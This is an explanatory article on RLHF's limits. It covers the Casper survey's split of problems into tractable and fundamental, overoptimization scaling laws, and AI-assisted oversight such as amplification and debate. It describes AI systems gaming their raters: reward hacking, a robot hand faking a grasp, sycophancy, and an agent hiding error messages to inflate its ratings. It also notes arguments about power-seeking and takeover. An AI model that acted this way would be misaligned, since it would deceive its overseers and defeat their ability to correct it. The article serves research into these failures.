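# How judging RLHF's problems fundamental shaped alignment research priorities

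## How training on human ratings works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the system in training learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour, as is the case for most of what they want from a chatbot. The method grew out of research on video games and simulated robots, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022. Developers now combine it with other methods. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as one part of a longer process that also includes training on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check such as a test suite supplies the score.

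From 2015 on, many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, judged that training on human ratings (RLHF) would stop working once AI systems could do work that their raters could not check. That judgement became a reason to fund other research. Whether it was right depends a good deal on the details of how the method works.

### From verdicts to a trained model

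Human raters mostly compare responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with a team of about 40 contractors. A contractor saw a prompt with four to nine responses and ranked them. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons, so this is an efficient way to collect them. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a different contractor would have reversed roughly one judgment in four.

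Nobody can afford to have people judge every output a model produces during training, so the second step builds a substitute. The reward model is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number: given a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, it returns a score $r(x,y)$. The raters never supplied scores, only verdicts that one response beat another, and getting from verdicts to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

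$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that chess ratings work the same way. The gap between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other.

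Fitting the reward model then means finding scores that make the raters' actual verdicts as probable as possible. Training minimises this loss:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the collection of comparisons, $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the collection. A comparison adds 0.05 to the loss if the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower.

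The third step trains the policy, which is the model people will eventually use. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left unrestrained, this goes wrong quickly. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that language models trained this way often end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. So the quantity that training maximises includes a charge for drifting away from the starting model:

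$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} \,\right]$$

The average now runs over prompts and the policy's own responses to them. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the model before this step, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developers choose. A response that has become ten times as likely incurs a penalty of $2.3\beta$. On average, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), the penalty helps partly because it keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model saw in training, where the reward model's scores are meaningful. The 2017 work had no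 such penalty, but Lambert reports that most implementations in 2026 do.

On paper the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results to sum to one. Real training stops short of this distribution, but the formula shows how much a small difference in score can change a response's probability when $\beta$ is small.

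### Why judging looked like the easy part

The older alternatives were to write a reward function by hand or to demonstrate the behaviour. Hand-written rewards can lead to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it detects no mess, and so could earn full reward by disabling its own vision. Demonstration is hard for some machines, because a person cannot easily show a robot with many joints and a non-human shape how to move.

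Christiano and colleagues got around both when they trained a simulated robot, a hopping leg, to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. At intervals a person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. The researchers rated these clips themselves, but contractors did most of the rating in the paper's other experiments. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, a formula combining backward rotation, height and a couple of other terms. It worked, but the flip was less elegant.

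The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than numerical scores. The method also worked for language models. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Raters' preferences can't show whether the outputs they liked were actually better, but on everyday requests they usually are, which helps explain why developers adopted the method so widely.

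Training on human ratings relies on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can produce a good one. For example, anyone can see whether a robot did a backflip, even without knowing how to make it do one. Lambert counts this difference among the core intuitions for why comparison data works so well.

### What a comparison leaves out

Casper and colleagues give a small example in which a rater's honest reports steer training toward the worse option. Option A is worth 1, and the rater always sees that. Option B is worth 10, but the rater recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, even though B's average rating is 0.4 × 10 = 4, four times A's, and its true worth is ten times A's. The reward model doesn't receive this information because each comparison records only which option won, not by how much.

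More data would not help. Even with unlimited comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score that exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Under the exact solution above, with $\beta$ at 0.1 (a value picked for illustration), a policy that started out choosing A and B equally often ends up choosing A, the worse option, about 98% of the time, although only 60% of the verdicts favoured it.

Numerical scores would give the right result in this particular case, since B's average of 4 is higher than A's 1. But they take more effort, and raters calibrate them poorly. And if the rater spots B's value less than one time in ten, B's average falls below 1 and numerical scores favour A too.

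### Good work and work that looks good

The rater in that example overlooks good work, but alignment researchers have worried more about raters who miss flaws. Suppose a model can write two programs, one correct and one subtly broken but convincing. A rater who can't tell them apart picks each half the time, so the reward model gives them equal scores and nothing in the training favours the correct one. If the broken program looks slightly tidier and wins 55% of comparisons, then by the same arithmetic as before, the odds of getting it over the correct one rise more than sevenfold.

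Something like this happened in 2017, when OpenAI was training a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let raters judge depth. But they could do this only because somebody knew that the hand was empty. The worry behind everything that follows is about work where nobody knows whether the system has succeeded, such as a long proof or a large body of code from a system that is better at the task than the people rating it.

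The search for a remedy is called scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI on work that unaided humans cannot evaluate reliably, usually with help from AI. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term mainly for cases where the designer has a way to judge the system's behaviour but can't use it often. For example, their cleaning robot should throw out a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask everyone in the office about every object. By the time of the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), the term also covered systems that surpass human expertise, whose work a rater might not be able to judge even with more time.

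### Three places where failure gets in

RLHF has weak points besides its raters. Casper and colleagues sort its problems by the step at which they arise, which matters because fixing one step can leave problems at the others.

The rating can be wrong, as with the robot hand. Flattery is a more familiar example. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. According to Lambert, such behaviour can result from comparisons that favour support over accuracy. Wrong ratings are also hard for developers to detect, because they usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people how they like the results, and this test repeats any mistake the original raters made.

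A reward model can learn the wrong reward even from correct ratings. In one experiment on the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program whose judgments always matched the true game score, and collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how language models can fail in a similar way, by producing text that the reward model scores very highly and human raters score badly. Raters would catch these failures if asked, so collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs helps.

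*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. The paper proves that, over the full range of possible policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a target. The theorem shows that the stand-in can be raised in a way that lowers the true reward, but it doesn't estimate how often training will do so.

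Finally, the policy can learn the wrong thing from correct rewards. Suppose the rater can verify the answer to every training question. A policy that gives true answers and a policy that gives whatever answers the rater will accept then earn identical rewards on every example. Their answers differ only later, on questions the rater cannot verify. Perfect ratings, a perfect reward model, or any number of extra comparisons on the same training questions would not have distinguished the two policies.

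### Judgements and bets, 2015 to 2026

- **2015:** Paul Christiano, later the lead author of the backflip paper, argues that methods for controlling AI must keep working as the systems become more capable.
- **2016:** Amodei and colleagues list scalable oversight among five practical problems in AI safety.
- **2017:** OpenAI and DeepMind researchers train the backflip on human comparisons.
- **2018:** Researchers at the same two organisations propose AI help for human judges, in the forms of amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling.
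- **August 2022:** OpenAI publishes a plan for alignment research that starts from human feedback and ends with AI systems doing the research.
- **January 2023:** Christiano publishes an assessment of the effects of RLHF research.
- **July 2023:** OpenAI announces its Superalignment team. In the same month Casper and colleagues divide RLHF's problems into tractable and fundamental ones, and recommend interpretability, the study of what a model computes internally, among the methods to use alongside it.
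- **December 2023:** OpenAI researchers publish results on weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's labels.
- **May 2024:** OpenAI disbands the Superalignment team.
- **September 2026:** The current version of Lambert's textbook describes over-optimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while real quality falls, as a problem that RLHF can never fully solve.

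## The 2023 survey that divided RLHF's problems into tractable and fundamental

In July 2023, Casper and 31 coauthors published a survey containing the most explicit public classification of RLHF's problems. Of the 23 problems they listed, they labelled 13 tractable, because better methods could address them within RLHF, and 10 fundamental, because overcoming them would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

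The survey came too late to have prompted most of the research that a fundamental limitation of RLHF would justify funding. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) is dated 5 July, about three weeks before the survey appeared. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the new team's leaders already believed people would not be able to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. The main proposals for giving human judges help from AI were already five years old. The survey is therefore better evidence of what alignment researchers thought by 2023, and why, than of what changed research funding.

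### The labels and the reasons for them

An appendix gives a reason for each label, usually in a sentence or two. The table below paraphrases these reasons, except for the words "marginal" and "trivial", which are quoted.

| Step | Problem | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Representative raters who give good feedback are hard to find | Tractable | Developers can select and train raters better |
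| Feedback | Some raters have harmful biases and opinions | Tractable | Same remedy |
| Feedback | A single rater can poison the data | Tractable | Better selection and quality checks |
| Feedback | Raters make simple mistakes | Tractable (marginal) | Better working conditions and checks help, though some mistakes will remain |
| Feedback | Raters see only part of the situation | Tractable | Developers can show raters everything the policy observes, though perhaps not in a form that is easy to follow |
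| Feedback | Raters cannot judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited, so a solution would stop using human feedback the way RLHF does |
| Feedback | Raters can be misled | Fundamental | Nobody can fully overcome human fallibility, especially under optimization pressure from the policy |
| Feedback | Data collection can introduce biases | Tractable | Better data curation |
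| Feedback | Quality trades off against cost | Fundamental | Diverse, high-quality examples take more effort |
| Feedback | Rich feedback trades off against efficient feedback | Fundamental | Richer annotations take more effort |
| Reward model | One person's values are hard to express as a reward function | Fundamental (marginal) | Better modelling helps, but nobody can model context perfectly |
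| Reward model | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental (trivial) | This limits AI alignment in general |
| Reward model | Reward models can generalise badly from correct labels | Fundamental (marginal) | Better sampling helps, but a finite sample cannot cover unlimited cases |
| Reward model | Optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Fundamental | Hacking is always possible if the reward model is imperfect |
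| Reward model | Reward models are hard and expensive to evaluate | Tractable | Developers can run thorough, expensive evaluations |
| Policy | Policies are hard to optimize | Tractable | Advances in reinforcement learning |
| Policy | Adversaries can exploit policies | Tractable (marginal) | Robust optimization helps, though certified robustness has been out of reach |
| Policy | Policies can fail in deployment despite correct rewards | Fundamental (marginal) | Same reason as for reward models that generalise badly |
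| Policy | Optimal agents tend to seek power | Fundamental | Power is useful to agents |
| Policy | The pretrained model introduces biases | Tractable | Better base models |
| Policy | Training narrows the range of outputs | Tractable | Algorithms that aim for a chosen spread of outputs |
| Joint training | The reward model and the policy shift each other's data | Tractable | Training both at the same time, among other strategies |
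| Joint training | Efficiency is hard to balance against overfitting | Tractable | Better training methods |

The survey labels four of the five reward-model problems fundamental, the highest share of any category. Only two of the ten fundamental problems, those on difficult tasks and misleading outputs, are about raters who cannot tell good work from bad. These are the two that matter for scalable oversight, and the survey had some evidence for them. In one experiment, for example, raters with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

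Later authors sometimes describe the survey as if it were mostly about those two. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes it as separating tractable problems with reward models from irreducible limits on what human evaluators can assess. But the survey classified most of the problems with reward models as fundamental.

### How firm the line is

The sentence introducing the appendix's reasons reverses the definition of a fundamental problem. It says that better RLHF can ease many of these problems, but that "they could be fully addressed with RLHF". The next sentence says that developers should therefore avoid RLHF or compensate for its failures, which follows only if the authors meant "could not". The discussion section confirms this by describing the same problems as ones that "cannot be fully solved by RLHF".

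A bigger difficulty is that the survey does not hold every problem to the same standard. Better working conditions would reduce raters' simple mistakes, and better sampling would reduce the errors of reward models that generalise badly, but neither kind of error can be eliminated. Yet the survey labels the first problem tractable and the second fundamental. If a problem is fundamental whenever RLHF can't remove it completely, then raters' mistakes are fundamental too, and so, probably, are adversarial attacks. If a large reduction is enough to make a problem tractable, then several of the problems labelled fundamental should be labelled tractable instead.

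Casper and colleagues call the distinction "soft" in a footnote and mark five entries as marginal. They also call the label on conflicting human values trivial, because the problem isn't specific to RLHF. Without those six entries, 11 tractable problems and 6 fundamental ones remain. The remaining fundamental problems are difficult tasks, misled raters, the two trade-offs in collecting feedback, reward hacking and power-seeking.

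### Where RLHF ends

Whether a problem needs "a method that is no longer RLHF" depends on what counts as RLHF. The survey defines RLHF as a combination of human feedback, a reward model and policy training.

Suppose a rater judging a long program uses an AI assistant that points out possible bugs. This is still RLHF by the three-part definition, because a person gives the verdict and the other two steps are unchanged. But the survey calls difficult tasks a fundamental problem because a solution would stop using human feedback in the way RLHF does. By that reasoning, a developer who adds the assistant is no longer using RLHF. The survey discusses AI assistance among methods that can "replace or combine with" parts of RLHF, which doesn't settle whether the assisted version counts as RLHF.

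Another appendix stretches the boundary further with a more realistic mathematical model of feedback, which includes a function for what the rater sees. The authors note that this could be more than the policy's output, for example if the rater uses interpretability tools. So a rater who inspects the policy's internal computations before choosing between two answers would still be giving feedback that fits their model.

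Whether a method counts as RLHF matters because AI-assisted oversight and interpretability are two of the main things people proposed to fund in response to RLHF's limits. If AI-assisted rating works and counts as RLHF, then judging difficult tasks was a tractable problem. With the same raters, assistant and results, the problem would be fundamental if assisted rating didn't count as RLHF.

The boundary also excludes methods that share most of RLHF's problems. Casper and colleagues leave out methods that train a policy on written comments without a reward model. By the same rule, direct preference optimization (DPO) isn't RLHF either, because it trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. But DPO uses the same raters' comparisons, so a rater who prefers a convincing wrong answer does just as much harm.

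### Four meanings of "fundamental"

The ten fundamental entries make at least four different claims, and some entries make more than one.

Some of the claims are true by definition. If RLHF means using unaided human judgement, it can't include aided judgement. That is a reason to fund aided judgement only if aided judgement works better, which the definition doesn't show.

Other entries describe limits that are unavoidable in practice. Good feedback costs money, detailed feedback takes longer, and no finite set of examples covers every situation. Reward hacking is also one of these limits, insofar as it happens because no real reward model is perfect. Every method that learns from data has limits like these. A developer needs to know how much error remains at a given cost, and how quickly more spending reduces it.

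A third claim is that RLHF will fail above some level of capability. According to this argument, raters can judge a summary of a short article but won't be able to judge work by a system far better at the task than they are. The entry on misled raters is similar, because a more capable policy can find more persuasive errors. These are predictions, and the survey doesn't estimate where the threshold lies, so a funder can't tell from it when an alternative to RLHF has to be ready.

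Finally, some limits apply to AI alignment as a whole. Casper and colleagues say this explicitly about conflicting values, since no system can satisfy groups who want incompatible things. Power-seeking is at least partly in this category, because they attribute it to power being useful to agents, which is true wherever the rewards came from. The same goes for policies that learn the wrong lesson from correct rewards.

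Of these four, the prediction about capability gives the best reason to fund an alternative, because a different method might keep working after unaided raters stop being useful. This holds only if the alternative doesn't have the same limit, which is hard to show. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner, so the person can still be misled. An AI assistant might catch errors that raters miss, but somebody has to make sure the assistant is trustworthy. Casper and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem and conclude from it that AI feedback can't be a complete solution. Verifiable rewards have no rater to fool, but a policy can learn to pass a test suite without solving the problem.

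Any of these might still do better than plain RLHF, but calling RLHF's problem fundamental doesn't show that. Someone would have to compare them with plain RLHF on work that unaided raters can't judge.

An earlier list came closer to sorting problems in a way that would help a funder. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023), posted on the forum LessWrong in January by someone who later co-wrote the survey, listed 20 problems. One group came from the weakness of current systems and might disappear as models grew. It included everyday chatbot failures and repetitive output. A second group, including deception and self-preservation, came from the incentives of reinforcement learning and would probably become more noticeable. The last four problems weren't specific to RLHF, since no technique then used on language models solved them.

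*Compendium of problems with RLHF* also addresses the boundary directly, borrowing a distinction between "vanilla" RLHF, roughly what OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and a broader version that uses RLHF as one building block. It lists problems with vanilla RLHF that the broader version should aim to solve. It suggests that feedback from an AI system guided by a set of written principles might address all four of the problems it lists under human feedback. The survey is far more thorough, with a stated criterion and evidence for each entry, but the post separates how bad a problem is now from whether it gets worse with scale, which the survey's labels combine.

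### Partial observability, labelled tractable

Two of the survey's labels can be checked against detailed work by other researchers. One is its label for partial observability, where raters see only part of what a system did. The survey proposes showing them the rest, which is roughly what happened with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when developers don't supply the information raters are missing. Anca Dragan, one of its co-authors, also advised on the survey. In the paper's model, the policy can see the full state of the world, but the rater sees only some observations and forms a belief about the state behind them. The rater then prefers whichever behaviour seems better on average under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats these preferences as accurate, so it trains the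 policy to look good to the rater.

Let $V(\pi)$ be the true average value of a policy's behaviour, and $V_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value that the rater perceives. The gap between them has two parts:

$$V_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - V(\pi) = E^{+}(\pi) - E^{-}(\pi)$$

$E^{+}$ is how much the rater overestimates the policy on average, and $E^{-}$ is how much the rater underestimates it. If no policy both looks best and is best, the one that looks best has a higher $V_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $V$ than the one that is best, so its gap on the left must be larger. That can happen only if its $E^{+}$ is larger or its $E^{-}$ is smaller. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the policy gains by making raters overestimate it. They call the second overjustification, where the policy does worse work to avoid being underestimated. They prove that, if each state always produces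 the same observation, RLHF that goes wrong in this way must lead to at least one of the two.

The main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving the computer alone is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and one with a hidden error is worth −6 because nobody knows what to fix. A rater who sees a log with no message can't tell a hidden failure from an installation that never happened. If the rater thinks a hidden failure has probability $p$, they value the empty log at $-6p$. The agent therefore gets a better rating for hiding a failure than for showing it unless $p$ is above 5/6.

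Too much suspicion also causes trouble. In another of their examples, a successful installation produces no message by default, so raters who distrust silence teach the agent to print long logs they would rather not read.

An obvious repair is to tell the training algorithm what raters can't see, so that it can correct for it. Sometimes this works. But Lang and colleagues prove that it can fail even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of what raters believe. Let $B$ be the matrix that turns the true values of behaviours into the values a rater expects after seeing the observations. Any change in the true values that $B$ turns into zero leaves every verdict exactly as it was. The values therefore remain uncertain up to the set

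$$\ker B \,\cap\, \operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

where $\ker B$ contains the changes that raters would never notice, and $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ contains the value assignments that some reward function could produce. In the first example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. Comparisons reveal only an average of the two, so a reward function that wildly overvalues the version with hidden errors fits the data perfectly. In the example with long logs, this uncertainty vanishes and the data do determine the right values.

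The corrected algorithm found the best policy in three of four small simulations, and the ordinary one found it in none. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the data would not be enough to identify the best policy.

The theorems are consistent with the survey's "tractable" label, because they apply only when raters lack information. If raters see everything and choose according to the standard model, enough comparisons determine the right values, up to a constant that makes no difference. But the survey's remedy looks much less practical for an agent that works for hours and leaves thousands of lines of logs. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that limited time or attention can amount to partial observability even when all the information is available. It's then hard to say how the problem differs from raters' inability to judge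 difficult tasks, which the survey calls fundamental.

### Reward hacking, labelled fundamental

The survey calls reward hacking fundamental on the grounds that reinforcement learning can always exploit an imperfect reward model. Like the theorem by Skalse and colleagues on unhackable rewards, this argument shows that damage is possible but not how much to expect.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set out to measure overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human raters, and labelled 100,000 comparisons with it. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized policies against them. They then tracked how the gold score changed as each policy moved away from its starting point, measuring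 the distance as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence.

They tried two ways of optimizing. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The other was reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF. The gold scores followed these formulas, with the starting score set to zero:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

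The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $a$ describes how much the policy really improves at first, and $b$ how quickly the reward model becomes misleading. As $d$ grows, the score rises, peaks and falls. For best-of-$n$, it peaks at $d = a/2b$, and all the gains are gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the gains are gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

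Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mostly because the policy starts producing outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher, and would keep doing so well past the point where extra length helps. If the reward model's errors were only well-behaved random noise, optimizing against it would waste some effort, but the gold score would keep rising.

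Larger reward models did less damage. With reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed with the reward model's size, while $b$ fell smoothly. Because $b$ appears in an exponent, even a modest fall moves the peak much further out. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, the reward models were barely better than chance. The effect of data was less regular, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work never found an explicit law for it. The policy's size made little difference: a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring, but only two sizes were compared.

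The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports the general picture with a mathematical result that the loss from using an imperfect reward grows as the reward's error increases and as the penalty weakens.

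What about collecting fresh labels as training goes on? Gao and colleagues didn't run that experiment, but under some simplifying assumptions they extended their formula to training in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,\big(a - b\log d + b\log k\big) = d\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

If the number of rounds grows in proportion to the distance, $d/k$ stays constant. As long as the steps are short enough to help, the score then rises in a straight line. They expect the formula to fail when the steps get very short, so the line is not a literal prediction. Still, it suggests that developers can hold off this kind of reward hacking by paying for more labels, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only a different method could overcome the problem.

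Switching from RLHF to methods such as DPO, which train no reward model, wouldn't remove the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods. With GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

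On this evidence, reward hacking is fundamental mainly in the practical sense that it never goes away, though developers can measure and reduce it. The important exception is when raters themselves prefer the wrong answer, which these experiments could not test because the gold model's labels were right by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also note that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas might not hold for policies that were. More labels would not help against a policy that fools the labellers.

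### Formal impossibility claims

Since 2025 several papers have tried to put RLHF's limits on a mathematical footing. Their theorems are only as relevant as their assumptions.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) presents a theorem called "RLHF Goodhart Inevitability". The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the text a system produces, that the user's benefit depends only on what the system does, and that training favours text that sounds helpful. It concludes that the system will, on average, overstate how closely it follows instructions. This applies to an agent that reports having checked every file when the rater reads only the report. If the rater can also see which files the agent opened, the first assumption fails. The theorem is therefore about partial observability, which the survey labels tractable.

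Other results concern disagreement among people. According to *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that a linear reward model trained on comparisons can score a response below one that is worse in every respect. This result is surprising, but it is about linear reward models. Qiu proved in 2025 that combining preferences from a finite sample of people is subject to a version of Arrow's theorem, the classic proof that no voting system with three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Such a limit would apply to any method that has to combine conflicting preferences. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, raises the broader possibility that specific behaviours can't be removed without harming a model's general abilities.

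The most sweeping claim about RLHF itself comes from Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a workshop paper that describes an "alignment trilemma". It holds that no RLHF system can be representative of diverse human values, robust to attacks and changed circumstances, and affordable to train, all at once. Being affordable here means that the cost grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. For a global population, the paper puts the cost of combining high representativeness with high robustness at no less than the order of

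$$2^{\,d_{\text{context}}}$$

operations, where $d_{\text{context}}$ is the number of dimensions along which situations vary. With 50 dimensions, that factor is already about $10^{15}$.

The paper states this bound without deriving it, and the bound doesn't obviously follow from the paper's definitions. Under those definitions, a policy is representative if the reward model's estimate of its value is close to the average over the whole population. But estimating an average doesn't get much harder as a population grows. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average from a random sample of about 10,000 people is normally within 0.01 of the population average for any one policy, even if the population is the whole world. A policy could also meet this definition while serving a minority very badly, because only the average counts.

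Robustness has a similar problem. Under the definition, a policy is robust if it performs acceptably under most disturbances drawn from some range. The argument that robustness is infeasible relies on a much stricter requirement, that the policy withstand the single worst disturbance. Sahoo and colleagues themselves describe their calculations as sketches that may overstate the resources needed in particular cases. They also suggest relaxing the requirements, such as by aiming for about 30 core values instead of every cultural preference, or testing against 100 realistic scenarios instead of $2^{100}$ possible ones.

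Even a complete proof of the trilemma would be a weak argument for switching methods. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that similar trade-offs affect debate and constitutional AI, in which an AI system gives feedback based on written principles.

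## AI help for human raters, from amplification to OpenAI's 2022 plan

The people who built RLHF expected it to fall short. In January 2023, Paul Christiano explained why he had worked on it, in reply to critics who thought the research had done more harm than good, partly by speeding up commercial AI. He wrote that since 2015 he had thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was for people to evaluate its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He also expected simple versions of this approach to run into two difficulties. Consequences are hard to evaluate, and even if people were good at evaluating them, a system might turn on its overseers too quickly for them to detect or correct it.

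Christiano had several reasons for building the simple version first. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for much more mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in how it might fail on more powerful systems. The fixes he had in mind also involved learning from expensive judgements, so nobody could test them until the basic method worked. He also thought people would learn more about RLHF's failures from a working system than from arguments, some of which he considered weak.

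He admitted that he didn't know whether the two difficulties would become fatal before or after AI systems were powerful enough to transform society completely. He wrote that almost all the arguments apply to systems above human level, and that it wasn't clear how far above. He thought the existing arguments couldn't justify a 90% rather than a 50% probability that systems would become deceptive despite simple countermeasures. This uncertainty is a reason to start work on improvements early, but it doesn't justify concluding that RLHF was a dead end.

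The publication record supports this account, which was written years later and could have made the plan look tidier than it was. The three best-known proposals for giving raters AI help appeared between May and November 2018, within eighteen months of the backflip paper, and five of that paper's six authors co-wrote at least one of them.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, gave a similar account in 2022. Her essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* argued that AI systems would probably take over if companies raced ahead with training on human feedback alone. When a reader asked why safety-minded people worked on RLHF, Cotra replied that many of them, certainly including Christiano, agreed with her about where pure human feedback would lead. She gave three reasons why they had worked on it anyway. Human feedback was better than fully automatic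 rewards, such as points for winning games or predicting the next word. Researchers needed it to work fairly well before they could test proposals such as debate. It also gave them a realistic baseline for judging whether cleverer methods were improvements.

By 2022 Cotra thought those reasons mostly no longer applied. She advised people focused on safety not to spend much more time refining pure human feedback, for example by getting more out of each rating, and she reported that the alignment practitioners she had talked to largely agreed. She had modest hopes for debate. If AI systems were good at pointing out dangers in one another's outputs, she thought, developers would catch problems that plain human feedback missed, and models could get smarter before they became a threat.

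### Three ways to check a codebase

Suppose a model has written a large codebase and a rater has to decide whether it contains serious flaws. Reading all of it would take months, and the rater would still miss things. Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, all proposed in 2018, each give the rater a different kind of help.

Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed, starts with a model that can answer small questions about code. To judge a whole codebase, the rater breaks the task into smaller questions, such as whether the login module rejects expired passwords or whether the billing and accounting modules round numbers the same way. Copies of the model answer these, and the rater combines the answers into a verdict. The rater and the copies together are slower than the model but can judge more than either could alone. Developers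 then train a new model to give the team's verdict in one step. This model replaces the copies in the next round, so the rater can ask bigger questions each time the process repeats. A flaw that appears only when several modules interact may go unnoticed if nobody thinks to ask about it, and later rounds can inherit mistakes from earlier ones.

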